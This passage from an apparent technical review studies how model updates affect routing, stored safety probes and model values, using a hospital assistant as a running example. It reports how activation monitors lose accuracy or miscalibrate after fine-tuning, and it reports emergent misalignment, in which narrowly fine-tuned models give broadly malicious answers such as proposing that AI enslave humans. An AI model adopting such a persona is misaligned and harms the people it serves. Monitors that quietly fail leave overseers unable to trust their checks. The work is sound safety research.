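### What a steadier router costs

If the hospital froze the router completely, the router could not score a new expert and would never give it any weight. A frozen router may also choose badly among the old experts when the inputs are unfamiliar. *Routing by Analogy* (Lyu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) keeps the frozen router but adds a memory of earlier cases, each stored with the choice of experts that worked best for it. Stored choices count for more when their cases closely resemble the new input. If no stored case is similar, the method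 uses the frozen router's choice. This method did better than the original model and about as well as supervised fine-tuning. With a memory of home-monitoring cases, the hospital could keep the old routes for ward notes that resemble none of those cases.

Liu, Nguyen and Salim (2026) argue in *CP-MoE* that systems which train an expert for each task and then freeze it transfer little between tasks and generalise poorly to new ones. They also criticise load balancing, a common practice that pushes the router to use all experts about equally to keep hardware in use, because it can send inputs to unsuitable experts when tasks arrive one after another. Their method briefly trains a temporary expert on each new task, then steers the router towards existing experts with similar representations. It lets those experts keep learning but penalises changes to their important weights, so it doesn't preserve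 the weights exactly.

Guo and colleagues let the router keep learning but penalise it for changing how it routes old classes. For each old class, they record the average weight the router gives each expert and use these weights as a target, with zero for every expert added later. The penalty is the KL divergence between this target and the current weights. In the hospital example, the target is (0.73, 0.27, 0) and the current weights are (0.42, 0.16, 0.42), which gives a penalty of 0.55. If training lowers the third expert's score from 2 to −2, its weight and the penalty both fall to about 0.01, and top-2 selection would no longer choose that expert.

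The method stores the mean and variance of the router's inputs for each class and generates artificial inputs from them, so it doesn't need the old images. But the penalty can bias the router towards old experts even for new classes, so Guo and colleagues add a second penalty on experts that handle more than the average load. On one difficult image collection, final accuracy over all classes was 57.9% with neither penalty, 59.7% with the first and 61.8% with both.

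Xie and colleagues instead constrain how the router's weights can move. They track the directions that the router's inputs have used so far. Like GuardSpace, their method allows updates along directions that old inputs barely use. Along heavily used directions, it rescales updates instead of blocking them. When they blocked updates along those directions completely, average accuracy on six tasks fell from 67.1% to 61.7%.

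Even the milder constraint can limit new learning. In the experiment where it raised average accuracy to 61.3%, it lowered accuracy on the newest task from 65.8% to 62.6%. On a longer sequence of ten tasks, the full method, which also protects the experts, scored 54.5% on the last task, while an unconstrained mixture scored 67.0%. The full method's average over all ten tasks was slightly higher, at 46.5% against 44.5%.

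Developers can avoid the problem on old inputs by switching the new expert off. In *PERA*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated humanoid robot whose controller was a frozen mixture of eight experts, plus one that is always active. For each new task, they trained one more expert and its scoring weights, together about 1% of the controller's size. The robot learned all ten new tasks, including dive rolls and climbing onto a step. With the new expert off, the controller responds to any input exactly as it did originally, and the robot could still perform all 126 of its old motions.

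The robot completed 72% of its attempts at some fast dances with one of the new experts on and 59% with it off, even though that expert had not been trained on those dances. The effect was helpful here, but it shows that a new expert can affect behaviour well outside its own task. As with a separate adapter, somebody has to decide when to use the new expert.

Another approach is to train the experts to work well even when the router chooses badly. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) tested this by forcing each token to use experts from the middle of the router's ranking. The loss of the model trained this way increased by 4.3% less than that of an ordinary mixture. This modest gain wouldn't keep a harm score above a fixed threshold.

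### Mixtures of experts on the four tests

The table compares the main designs in the same way as the earlier table on frozen and reserved weights.

| Design | Weights | Activations | Outputs | Correcting an old concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New experts, shared layers still training | Exact for old experts only | No guarantee | Penalty for change, on new text | Possible |
| New experts on a frozen model, router free | Exact except in the router | No guarantee | No guarantee | Possible through new experts |
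| The same, with a penalty on rerouting | Exact except in the router | Close for recorded classes | Close for recorded classes | Discouraged for recorded classes |
| Constrained router and experts | Free to change within limits | No guarantee | No guarantee | Possible, but slower |
| New expert with a switch | Exact | Exact with the switch off | Exact with the switch off | Only with the switch on |

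With a mixture of experts, the developers could correct the mistake about the mother and newborn who share a record number by training a new expert on the pharmacist's corrections and having the router send such orders to it. The old experts would handle everything else. But these orders are old cases, so a penalty on rerouting would work against the correction by pushing the new expert's weight on them towards zero.

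Even without the penalty, the correction depends on the router's input. If the frozen layers below the router represent the mother and the newborn as one patient, the router may be unable to distinguish their orders, and so could not send only the newborn's to the new expert. The developers would then have to change those layers or give the router other information, such as the patient's date of birth.

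## Whether old probes still read the same concept

The hospital's developers fitted their harm probe to the activations of one version of the assistant. Most methods described so far let later training change those activations, so the probe could stop working even if the assistant still handles ward orders well. Several researchers have measured how often this happens by storing a probe, updating the model and testing the probe again.

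### Stored probes after twelve kinds of update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each probe detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or requests that a model should refuse. It used the activations at the last token of the prompt in one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions of it on different subsets of the examples. Duan then applied twelve kinds of update to the models without changing the probes. Three of the updates were available only for Qwen, so there were 2,520 pairings of a probe with an updated model.

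Duan scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful request, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The study fixed its criteria before the full run. It counted only probes that started with an AUC of at least 0.75, classed a drop of 0.05 or more as large, and classed a probe as unusable if it ended below 0.70.

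Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. The others used LoRA, which trains a small correction to the model's weights. The correction was kept separate, merged into the weights, or trained on top of a quantized model.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
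| Quantization of the weights only, other methods | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization, unlike LoRA training, is designed to keep a model's behaviour the same, and it evidently also keeps most of the activations a probe needs. Merging the LoRA weights into the model made almost no difference, since it doesn't change what a layer computes.

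The results also depended on the concept being probed. Across all updates, 57% of cases with personal-information probes showed a large drop, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests to refuse. Duan suggests that personal information is a fine detail of the text, which training can displace more easily than a broad theme. Some of the LoRA adapters were also trained to rewrite text containing personal information, which probably made the damage worse. But LoRA training on refusal left the refusal probes comparatively stable, so training that targets a behaviour doesn't always disable the probe for it.

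The hospital's concept of harm may be more like personal information than a broad theme, because whether a dose is dangerous can depend on a single digit or the patient's age.

### Repairing a probe without new labels

An old probe could fail because the update erased the distinction between harmful and harmless, or because it moved the distinction to another direction. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases. The median new probe recovered 98% of the lost AUC, so the updated activations usually still separated harmful from harmless examples, but along a different direction from the one the old probe used.

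Training a new probe takes labels, so Duan also tried a repair that needs none. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix *A* that turns the new activations back into the old ones as closely as possible. The old probe then scores the corrected activations:

σ(*u* · *Ah* + *c*)

Here *h* is the new model's activations, and *u* and *c* are the old probe's weights and constant. In the earlier example of a rotated residual stream, harm moved from (3, 0) to (0, 3) and the probe's raw score fell from 3 to 0. A matrix that undoes the quarter turn would bring the score back to 3. The hospital could do this without its pharmacist, but it would need a copy of the old model or a record of its activations.

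Duan tested this on 216 cases, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half its lost AUC or ended above 0.70, which is a low threshold. The two kinds of probe that had degraded most recovered much more than that. The personal-information probes returned to an AUC of 0.853–0.861, against 0.855 originally, and the harmful-request probes to 0.954–0.958, against 0.951. When Duan randomly matched old and new activations from different prompts, the resulting map made the probes much worse, which shows that an arbitrary map doesn't repair them.

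These repairs are further evidence that the distinction survives. If an update gave a dangerous order and a safe one identical activations, any map would send both to the same point, and the old probe would score them the same.

A repaired probe may still fail even when the two sets of activations fit closely. Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, used unlabelled text to move probes between entirely different models and found that better alignment didn't mean the probes transferred better. The hospital would therefore have to test a repaired probe on some labelled orders before relying on it.

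Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using only facts available before the update, such as the layer and the distance between the average activations of the two classes. If developers could recheck only 30% of their probes, using these predictions to choose them found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did. The predictions also worked for unfamiliar kinds of update, but for an unfamiliar model they were not clearly better than a lookup table.

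### Updates that go beyond LoRA

None of the twelve updates was full fine-tuning. The nearest comparison comes from *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), which tested probes for harmful requests on four base models and two successors of each. One successor was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples from a stronger model, mostly long pieces of reasoning. Training of this size usually changes all the weights, though Tsatsos doesn't confirm that DeepSeek's did.

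The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°, but the stored probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the kind of prompt they were trained on, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate collection of prompts.

A small example shows how a probe can still work after such a large turn. Suppose harmless prompts are centred on (0, 0) and harmful ones on (10, 0), and the probe's score is the first entry. If the harmful centre turns by 30°, it moves to about (8.7, 5). The typical harmful prompt now scores 8.7 instead of 10, still far above the typical harmless prompt's 0. In general, a turn of θ multiplies the separation in scores by cos θ, if nothing else changes. For the reasoning models, this predicts that the probes would keep 82–86% of the separation, but they kept 88–98%. Part of the turn was probably in directions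 that didn't affect the probes' scores.

Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Most of them turned by similar amounts in the reasoning models, so the change was not specific to the concept of harm. In a preliminary test, models trained with reinforcement learning had almost the same activations as the base model, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79–0.96 for the reasoning models.

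These results don't show that LoRA damages probes more than full fine-tuning does, because the two studies tested probes differently. Tsatsos picked the layer where harm was easiest to detect and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens, while Duan tested six fixed layers and used only the last token. Tsatsos also didn't test personal-information probes, which accounted for almost half of Duan's large drops. A fair comparison would train one model both ways on the same data and then test the same stored probe, which neither study did.

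*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* mainly tests forgetting, but it also compares full fine-tuning of GPT-2 with training that leaves the main network frozen. It doesn't test stored probes. Representations stayed similar across tasks at most layers with both methods, and under full fine-tuning the similarity fell most at the last layer. If that holds for other models, a probe in the middle of a fully fine-tuned network would be more likely to keep reading the same concept than one near the output.

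### The same ranking with a different threshold

AUC measures only whether harmful examples score higher than harmless ones. The hospital's assistant holds any order that scores above a fixed threshold, so its decisions can become wrong even when the AUC stays the same. In the example with the 30° turn, a threshold of 9 would have caught the typical harmful prompt before the turn and missed it afterwards.

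Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then used the same probe and threshold on a later public release of the model. The first nine tests mostly compared base models with their chat versions. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of them, and in the worst case it rose from 1% to 15%. The other nine tests mostly covered updates to existing chat models. The rate at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one. No probe's AUC changed by more than 0.006 in any of the 18 tests, so every probe still met Duan's criteria.

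The fall in false alarms was the more dangerous result. It came with a new release of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model, which also changed some of the model's settings. The probe's AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973, but the probe caught only 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%. A hospital in this position would see fewer unnecessary holds and might think the update had improved the assistant.

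Most of the change in false alarms came from shifts in the average and spread of the harmless scores. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises the average to 0.5, the same threshold flags about 3.4%. If the update also raises the standard deviation to 1.2, it flags about 6.4%. Shire and Kim found that these two shifts accounted for the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases.

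Developers who have kept their harmless prompts can easily fix this by running them through the new model and choosing a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the first group of tests, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target without any new labels. Because the ranking was preserved, the new threshold should also restore most of the lost detection.

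Duan's kind of repair is less reliable for this purpose. Shire and Kim fitted similar maps from the new activations to the old ones and kept the old threshold. With one common way of fitting the map, the false-alarm rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine tests in each group. A map that could only rotate or reflect the activations did better, but the rate was still off by that much in six tests of the first group and four of the second. The hospital would need to reset its threshold even after a successful realignment.

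The stage of training seems to matter too. When Shire and Kim followed OLMo-2 through its training as a chat model, false alarms rose almost sixfold after supervised fine-tuning, then by only about 5% at each of two later stages. That first stage also changed the prompt format, which may explain part of the jump. They cite a study of OLMo-3 and Qwen3 in which most of the damage to stored probes also came from the supervised stage. In that study, realignment often helped but sometimes made a probe worse.

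### Representational drift

Neuroscientists have found the same problem in animals, where the neurons that respond to a familiar place or smell can change over days and weeks while behavior stays the same. They call this representational drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a lasting change in how a network represents a task without a change in performance on that task, as opposed to forgetting, where performance also falls.

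Whether an artificial network drifts depends on how its developers protect old tasks. According to van der Veldt and colleagues, freezing the parts of the network dedicated to a task rules out drift, and penalizing changes to important weights discourages it. Replay allows drift because it trains later layers on old examples, so they can adjust as earlier layers change. The hospital's stored probe gets no such training, so it could gradually stop working even while replay keeps the assistant's answers on ward orders correct.

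*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026) tested these predictions. The researchers trained image networks on 20 tasks in turn, each with five kinds of object to recognise. After every task, they showed each network the same held-out images from the first task and compared its activations with the earlier ones. They trained ten networks with each of four methods: ordinary sequential training, elastic weight consolidation, replay with 300 stored examples of each kind of object, and a method that penalises changes in the network's answers.

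Replay protected the old tasks best, yet the activations for the first task's images drifted further from their original values with every new task, faster in later layers than in earlier ones. Penalising changes in the network's answers made the activations drift by an intermediate amount. Elastic weight consolidation with a very strong penalty almost froze the activations, but the network then learned later tasks badly.

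A second experiment used a recurrent network, which processes its input step by step and carries its activations forward. It learned 18 tasks from neuroscience, such as responding to a signal after a delay. With replay, accuracy on almost every earlier task stayed at 95% or more. But activations over a whole trial, measured at the start and again 17 tasks later, had a correlation of only 0.59. The timing of individual units' activity changed most (a correlation of 0.43), and their average activity changed least (0.63).

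Much of the structure survived this drift. Si and Qin tested whether the first network still treated the same images as similar to each other, using a score that ignores rotations and equals 1 if the pattern of similarities is unchanged. After 19 more tasks, the score was still about 0.68–0.80 in all but the earliest part of the network. This fits Duan's finding that a simple map can often make an old probe usable again, although a score of 0.68 is also consistent with real changes to the structure.

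### The cost of holding a representation still

If drift breaks probes, developers could try to prevent it. Si and Qin added a penalty to replay that anchored the first task's activations in two of the later layers:

loss = replay loss + λ × average of ‖h − h₀‖² / N

Here *h* is the current activations for an image from the first task, *h*₀ is the activations for the same image just after the network learned that task, *N* is the average squared length of the old activations, and λ sets the strength of the anchor.

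With a stronger anchor, the activations moved less and accuracy on the first task stayed the same, but the network learned new tasks less well.

Si and Qin caution that the penalty may hinder learning for reasons unrelated to drift, and that another kind of anchor might hinder it less. They also note that the network always knew which task it was doing, that the tasks always came in the same order, and that they compared methods without matching them for how much each learned or forgot. The anchoring experiment used only the image network, so a language model could behave differently.

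This anchor would heavily penalise the quarter turn that moves harm from (3, 0) to (0, 3), even though the turn loses no information. The squared distance is 18 and the squared length is 9, so the penalty is 2λ. A less restrictive anchor seems possible for a probe, because the hospital needs only the probe's score to stay the same. This new anchor could penalise only changes in *u* · *h*, one number per order, and let the activations move freely in every other direction.

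The effect on the probe would then depend on which direction it uses. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning* that networks keep reusing certain directions when they learn. They tracked how activations for old images moved as four pretrained image networks learned a second task, then picked the 8 to 24 directions with the most consistent movement. Later tasks moved the activations along these directions more than along comparable random ones. When the researchers gave two copies of a network different second tasks and then identical training, each copy's activations moved more along the directions from its own history.

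They then penalised movement along these directions while the networks learned their last task. This slowed learning more than penalising random directions did, even when both penalties removed a similar amount of movement. The effect on old tasks was less consistent. If the assistant learns about new kinds of patients by moving its activations along the direction for harm, preventing that movement could slow its learning considerably. If it mostly uses other directions, the hospital might be able to protect the probe without slowing learning much.

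### Crosscoders

A probe can show only what happened to a concept that somebody chose in advance. A crosscoder compares a model before and after fine-tuning without such a list. It describes activations as a sum of features, each with its own direction, and tries to use only a few features for any one token. Both versions of the model share the features' strengths but have their own directions:

h_old ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ aⱼ + a₀

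h_new ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ bⱼ + b₀

Here *f*ⱼ is the activation of feature *j*, *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ are its directions in the old and new models, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ are constants. If *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ have similar lengths, the models appear to share the feature. If *a*ⱼ has length zero, the feature appears to be new.

Early crosscoders produced many features that seemed to exist only in the fine-tuned model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that most of these were not new. The mistake came from the penalty used to keep the number of active features small. For each feature, the penalty was its strength times the combined length of its two directions, one in each model. If a concept was present but weak in the old model, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking its old direction to zero.

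The penalty could also split one concept in two. A shared feature with strength *f* and two directions of length 1 adds *f* × (1 + 1) = 2*f* to the penalty. Separate features for the old and new models add *f* + *f*, which is the same, so the penalty did not favor the shared feature. At the hospital, this could make it look as if home-monitoring training had deleted "patient harmed" and created a different concept, when "patient harmed" had not changed.

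Minder and colleagues checked each apparently new feature by measuring how well it helped explain the old model's activations. They also trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active features and doesn't penalise length, which removed most of the errors. They used it to find new features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, including features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several reasons to refuse a request. About 40% of the new features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

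The crosscoder's features don't capture everything that changed. The researchers put the old model's activations into the later layers of the chat model, added the chat model's version of all the features, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's usual output. Adding the features closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response but only 59% over whole responses. Finding no change in a concept with a crosscoder is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

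Small changes are especially easy to miss. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models, each fine-tuned to have one narrow quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving bad medical advice. Earlier crosscoders found a feature behind the quirk in at most six of them, because a rare feature does little to improve the overall description of the activations. The new version also has to describe the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations, and reserves most of its features for this. It found a relevant feature in all ten. It found no differences between two identical models, so it doesn't seem to invent them.

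Many of these features were not entirely new either. Adding the baking feature's direction to the original model's activations made that model endorse the false belief too, and adding the direction for harmful advice had a similar effect. Fine-tuning apparently made the models use something they could already represent.

Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active on different inputs. This matters for a goal concept because a feature can keep its direction and still stop covering the right cases. Tsatsos cites a study by Galichin and colleagues that found, in three model families, that features from the base model were still relevant in the chat model but were active in different patterns.

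### When the probe survives and the behaviour changes

In Si and Qin's recurrent network, almost all the old answers stayed the same while the activations changed a great deal. A probe can also keep working when the model's behaviour changes. Shire and Kim cite an experiment in which a stored probe could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones after developers had compressed the model, but this didn't guarantee that the model still refused the harmful ones. So a good score from the hospital's harm probe would not prove that the assistant still acts on what the probe detects.

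The hospital therefore has to check the probe and the assistant's answers separately after each update. For the probe, it can rerun stored ward orders, realign the activations if the ranking has worsened, and reset the threshold. Freezing a column avoids this work, as long as the probe keeps reading from that column.

None of these checks shows that the probe originally detected the right thing. Tsatsos's probes, at their default threshold, flagged 29–42% of requests that sounded harmful but were not, so they partly detected alarming language. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38–68%. Realignment would preserve an error like this because it is meant to reproduce the old activations. If the hospital's probe responds more to the word "overdose" than to the dose itself, only new cases labeled by the pharmacist would reveal it.

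## Effects on the values a model acts on

The hospital's checks on its harm probe and on ward orders could miss a change in how the assistant behaves elsewhere. Training on a single task can cause such a change, as in emergent misalignment, where harmful training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. According to Nature Asia's 2026 summary of the study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

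The 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). In a control described in the same paper, most of the broad misalignment went away when the researchers presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, so the apparent intention behind the code matters as well as the code itself.

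### Persona directions

One explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of characters from their training text, and harmful fine-tuning strengthens a malicious one. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters in GPT-4o's activations. They first showed that training on other bad data, such as wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance, has the same effect as training on insecure code. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

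They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits one model's activations into features much as a crosscoder does for two models. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after the harmful training and added each one's direction to the original model's activations. Ten of these features strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the most effective one, which they call the toxic persona, made GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

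Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

On this account, harmful training could give a character that doesn't mind harming patients more influence over the assistant's answers without adding or damaging a concept. The assistant could still represent "patient harmed" as accurately as before, and the hospital's probe could still detect that concept.

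The persona isn't always consistent, though. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some models gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether emergent misalignment is robust, based on LoRA experiments with one model. Misalignment rates are also hard to compare between studies. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and that some tests confuse misalignment with a loss of ability.

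### The same insecure code with LoRA and full fine-tuning

If a model already contains a malicious persona, the fine-tuning method may affect how much influence that persona gains. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested this with the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. They trained some copies with rank-32 LoRA and others with full fine-tuning on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples of insecure code. As a control, they trained other copies on secure answers to the same requests.

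They then asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, 100 times each. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so nonsense didn't count.

Over four runs of each method, 109 of 3,200 answers (3.4%) were misaligned after LoRA, compared with 11 (0.3%) after full fine-tuning. The rates for the secure-code controls were 0.1% and 0.2%. The base version of the model, which had no chat training, showed the same pattern at lower rates.

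The main runs used twice the learning rate for full fine-tuning as for LoRA, which could have explained the difference. When Drake and Eberstadt trained both at the higher rate with the same software, the gap remained, at 3.5% against 0.1%, though they ran each method only once. With its learning rate halved, full fine-tuning produced 7 misaligned answers out of 800, against 1 for its control, so it may have a small effect of its own.

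At the main learning rate, the share of misaligned answers fell as adapter rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. At about a third of that learning rate, the order reversed because the rank-1 adapter learned nothing and gave no misaligned answers. The amount of training therefore matters as well as the rank.

These rates are low, and the result may not extend far beyond this model. One of the four LoRA runs showed no effect. In Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, LoRA on insecure code produced at most about 2% misaligned answers at any rank. In Google's Gemma-2-27B, the effect was borderline, at 1.7% against 0.5% for the control. Drake and Eberstadt compared the two methods only within the Qwen2.5 family.

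### The persona as a shortcut

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that a small update lowers the loss on the training examples by strengthening a malicious persona, which is somewhat more likely to write insecure code. A small update has little room to encode anything more specific, but a larger one can encode the insecure coding habits directly, without relying on the persona.

Suppose the loss is 10. Strengthening the persona would lower it by 6, and learning each of ten specific coding habits would lower it by 1. An update with room for only one change lowers the loss most by strengthening the persona. An update with room for ten changes can bring the loss to zero by learning all ten habits, without strengthening the persona. It could also reach zero by strengthening the persona and learning four habits, so the extra room makes the persona change unnecessary but doesn't prevent it.

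To test the explanation, the researchers estimated a persona direction by subtracting the average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned ones, then measured how the loss changed as they moved the activations along this direction. Before training, the slope was −0.52 on insecure code and about zero for a random direction, so moving towards the persona lowered the loss. After full fine-tuning, the slope was only −0.004, as expected if the persona had become redundant.

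The result for secure code fits less well. The slope was −0.37, so the persona direction should have been a fairly good shortcut there too, but training on secure code caused almost no misalignment.

The weights provide further evidence. Fine-tuning on insecure code with LoRA concentrated the weight changes along the persona direction 3.7 times as much as chance would predict, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. This fits the earlier finding that LoRA adds intruder dimensions and full fine-tuning mostly doesn't. But the changes weren't concentrated along a second persona direction, which the researchers built by having the original chat model play evil and ethical characters.

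The size of the update doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Drake and Eberstadt penalised full fine-tuning for moving the weights away from their old values, misaligned answers never exceeded 1.1%, even with a penalty strong enough to stop the model from learning to write insecure code. They also tested the fully fine-tuned model at eight points during training and found no stage at which it took up the persona and later dropped it.

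### Bad medical advice

Full fine-tuning didn't prevent broad misalignment when the training data was bad medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt used 7,049 harmful answers to health questions and a matching set of good answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from the chat model after one run of each kind.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.8 | 0.1 |
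| Good medical advice | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1 | 22.1 |

Full fine-tuning on risky financial advice gave 13.9%, and on dangerous advice about extreme sports 6.4%. The sports advice was the most openly harmful of the four datasets, so the ranking isn't explained by how openly harmful the data is. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that bad medical advice is already close to general misalignment in the model's representations, so learning it brings in the persona regardless of the training method. They suggest that insecure code is further away, and that the model can learn it separately through a large update. However, their direct measure of this distance showed little difference between bad medical advice and insecure code.

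The hospital's situation is closer to the medical case, so the hospital couldn't rely on full fine-tuning for protection if the home-monitoring records contained bad advice. Relatively little bad advice might be enough to cause emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt report that in Wang and colleagues' experiments with mixed data, it took about 75% insecure code but only about 25% incorrect health advice.

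The damage would probably be worst in similar tasks. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful examples of advice, tutoring, critique and summarising, each in medicine, finance and sport. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. Bad home-monitoring advice might therefore affect the assistant's advice about money more than its summaries of ward notes.

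Learning from its own attempts can reduce how much a model forgets, but the model can still become misaligned. Askin and colleagues had a student model write its own answers to harmless prompts while a misaligned teacher model only rated how likely each word was. The student became misaligned, and more strongly than when it imitated the teacher's answers.

Further training can often reverse the damage. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples, and Askin and colleagues usually brought it close to zero with good examples of almost any task. But the repair may be incomplete. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which, after later harmless training, the misalignment no longer showed up in general tests but still appeared when prompts resembled the original training data.

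### Adding and removing the persona direction

To find out whether the persona direction causes misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt took it from a chat model trained with LoRA on insecure code and added it to the activations of the original base model, which had never trained on that code. The base model's share of misaligned answers rose from 0.55% to 3.55%, compared with 0.9% for a random direction of the same length. Repeats with directions from three other runs averaged 2.8%, against about 1.1% for random directions. They left out a fourth run because its model had given only one misaligned answer, too few to estimate a direction.

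The transplant didn't work on every model. Adding the same direction to the original chat model produced no misaligned answers in 800 attempts, while adding the direction built from evil and ethical characters at the same strength produced them 11.5% of the time. More than one direction can therefore cause misalignment, and a direction that affects one version of a model may have no effect on another.

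Removing a persona direction can also reduce misalignment. The chat model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 21% of the time. When Drake and Eberstadt removed that model's own persona direction from its activations, the rate fell to 10%. Removing a random direction left the rate at about 22%, and removing the insecure-code persona direction didn't lower it either.

Drake and Eberstadt also compared the persona directions from four kinds of harmful training. After they corrected for the uneven spread of the activations, the directions for code and medicine had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other pairs had 0.12 or less. Directions from repeated runs on code had similarities of 0.75–0.84, so noise alone doesn't explain the low figures. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found more overlap in Qwen2.5-14B, where four unrelated subjects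 shared a common core. If Drake and Eberstadt's figures are typical, a probe for one malicious persona could easily miss another.

Removing the direction during LoRA training on insecure code cut misaligned answers from an average of 5.1% to 1.2% over three runs, while removing a random direction made little difference. With full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, however, pushing the activations away from the persona during training increased misaligned answers from 19% to 28% after the researchers stopped pushing. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 24% to 50%. Drake and Eberstadt think training compensated by moving the model further towards the persona. Methods that keep updates out of chosen directions, such as the orthogonal projections described earlier, might therefore backfire on some data.

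Changing what the examples imply was more effective for insecure code. When the researchers added a statement that the user wanted the code for a legitimate security exercise, misaligned answers fell to zero in all three runs with the chat model. The model also wrote less insecure code afterwards. Developers can use this method only if they know what is wrong with their data.

### Whether smaller changes are safer

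A small or additive update leaves more of the original model alone than a large one does, but this doesn't necessarily make it safer. Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA models kept every original weight frozen, yet when trained on insecure code they had worse values than the fully fine-tuned models. While an adapter is on, the hospital therefore can't judge the values its assistant acts on by checking that the original weights are preserved.

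Small updates have done well in other experiments. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that LoRA and a similar method tended to improve models' safety scores, while methods that train only an added prompt tended to lower them. These figures compare each model with its original version, so they don't show whether full fine-tuning would have been worse. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for safety training and argues that LoRA better balances safety and general ability.

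*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) also used LoRA to make reasoning models safer, without the loss of reasoning ability that safety training often causes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), LoRA training reduced harmful answers, and a new probe could still detect harm in the activations.

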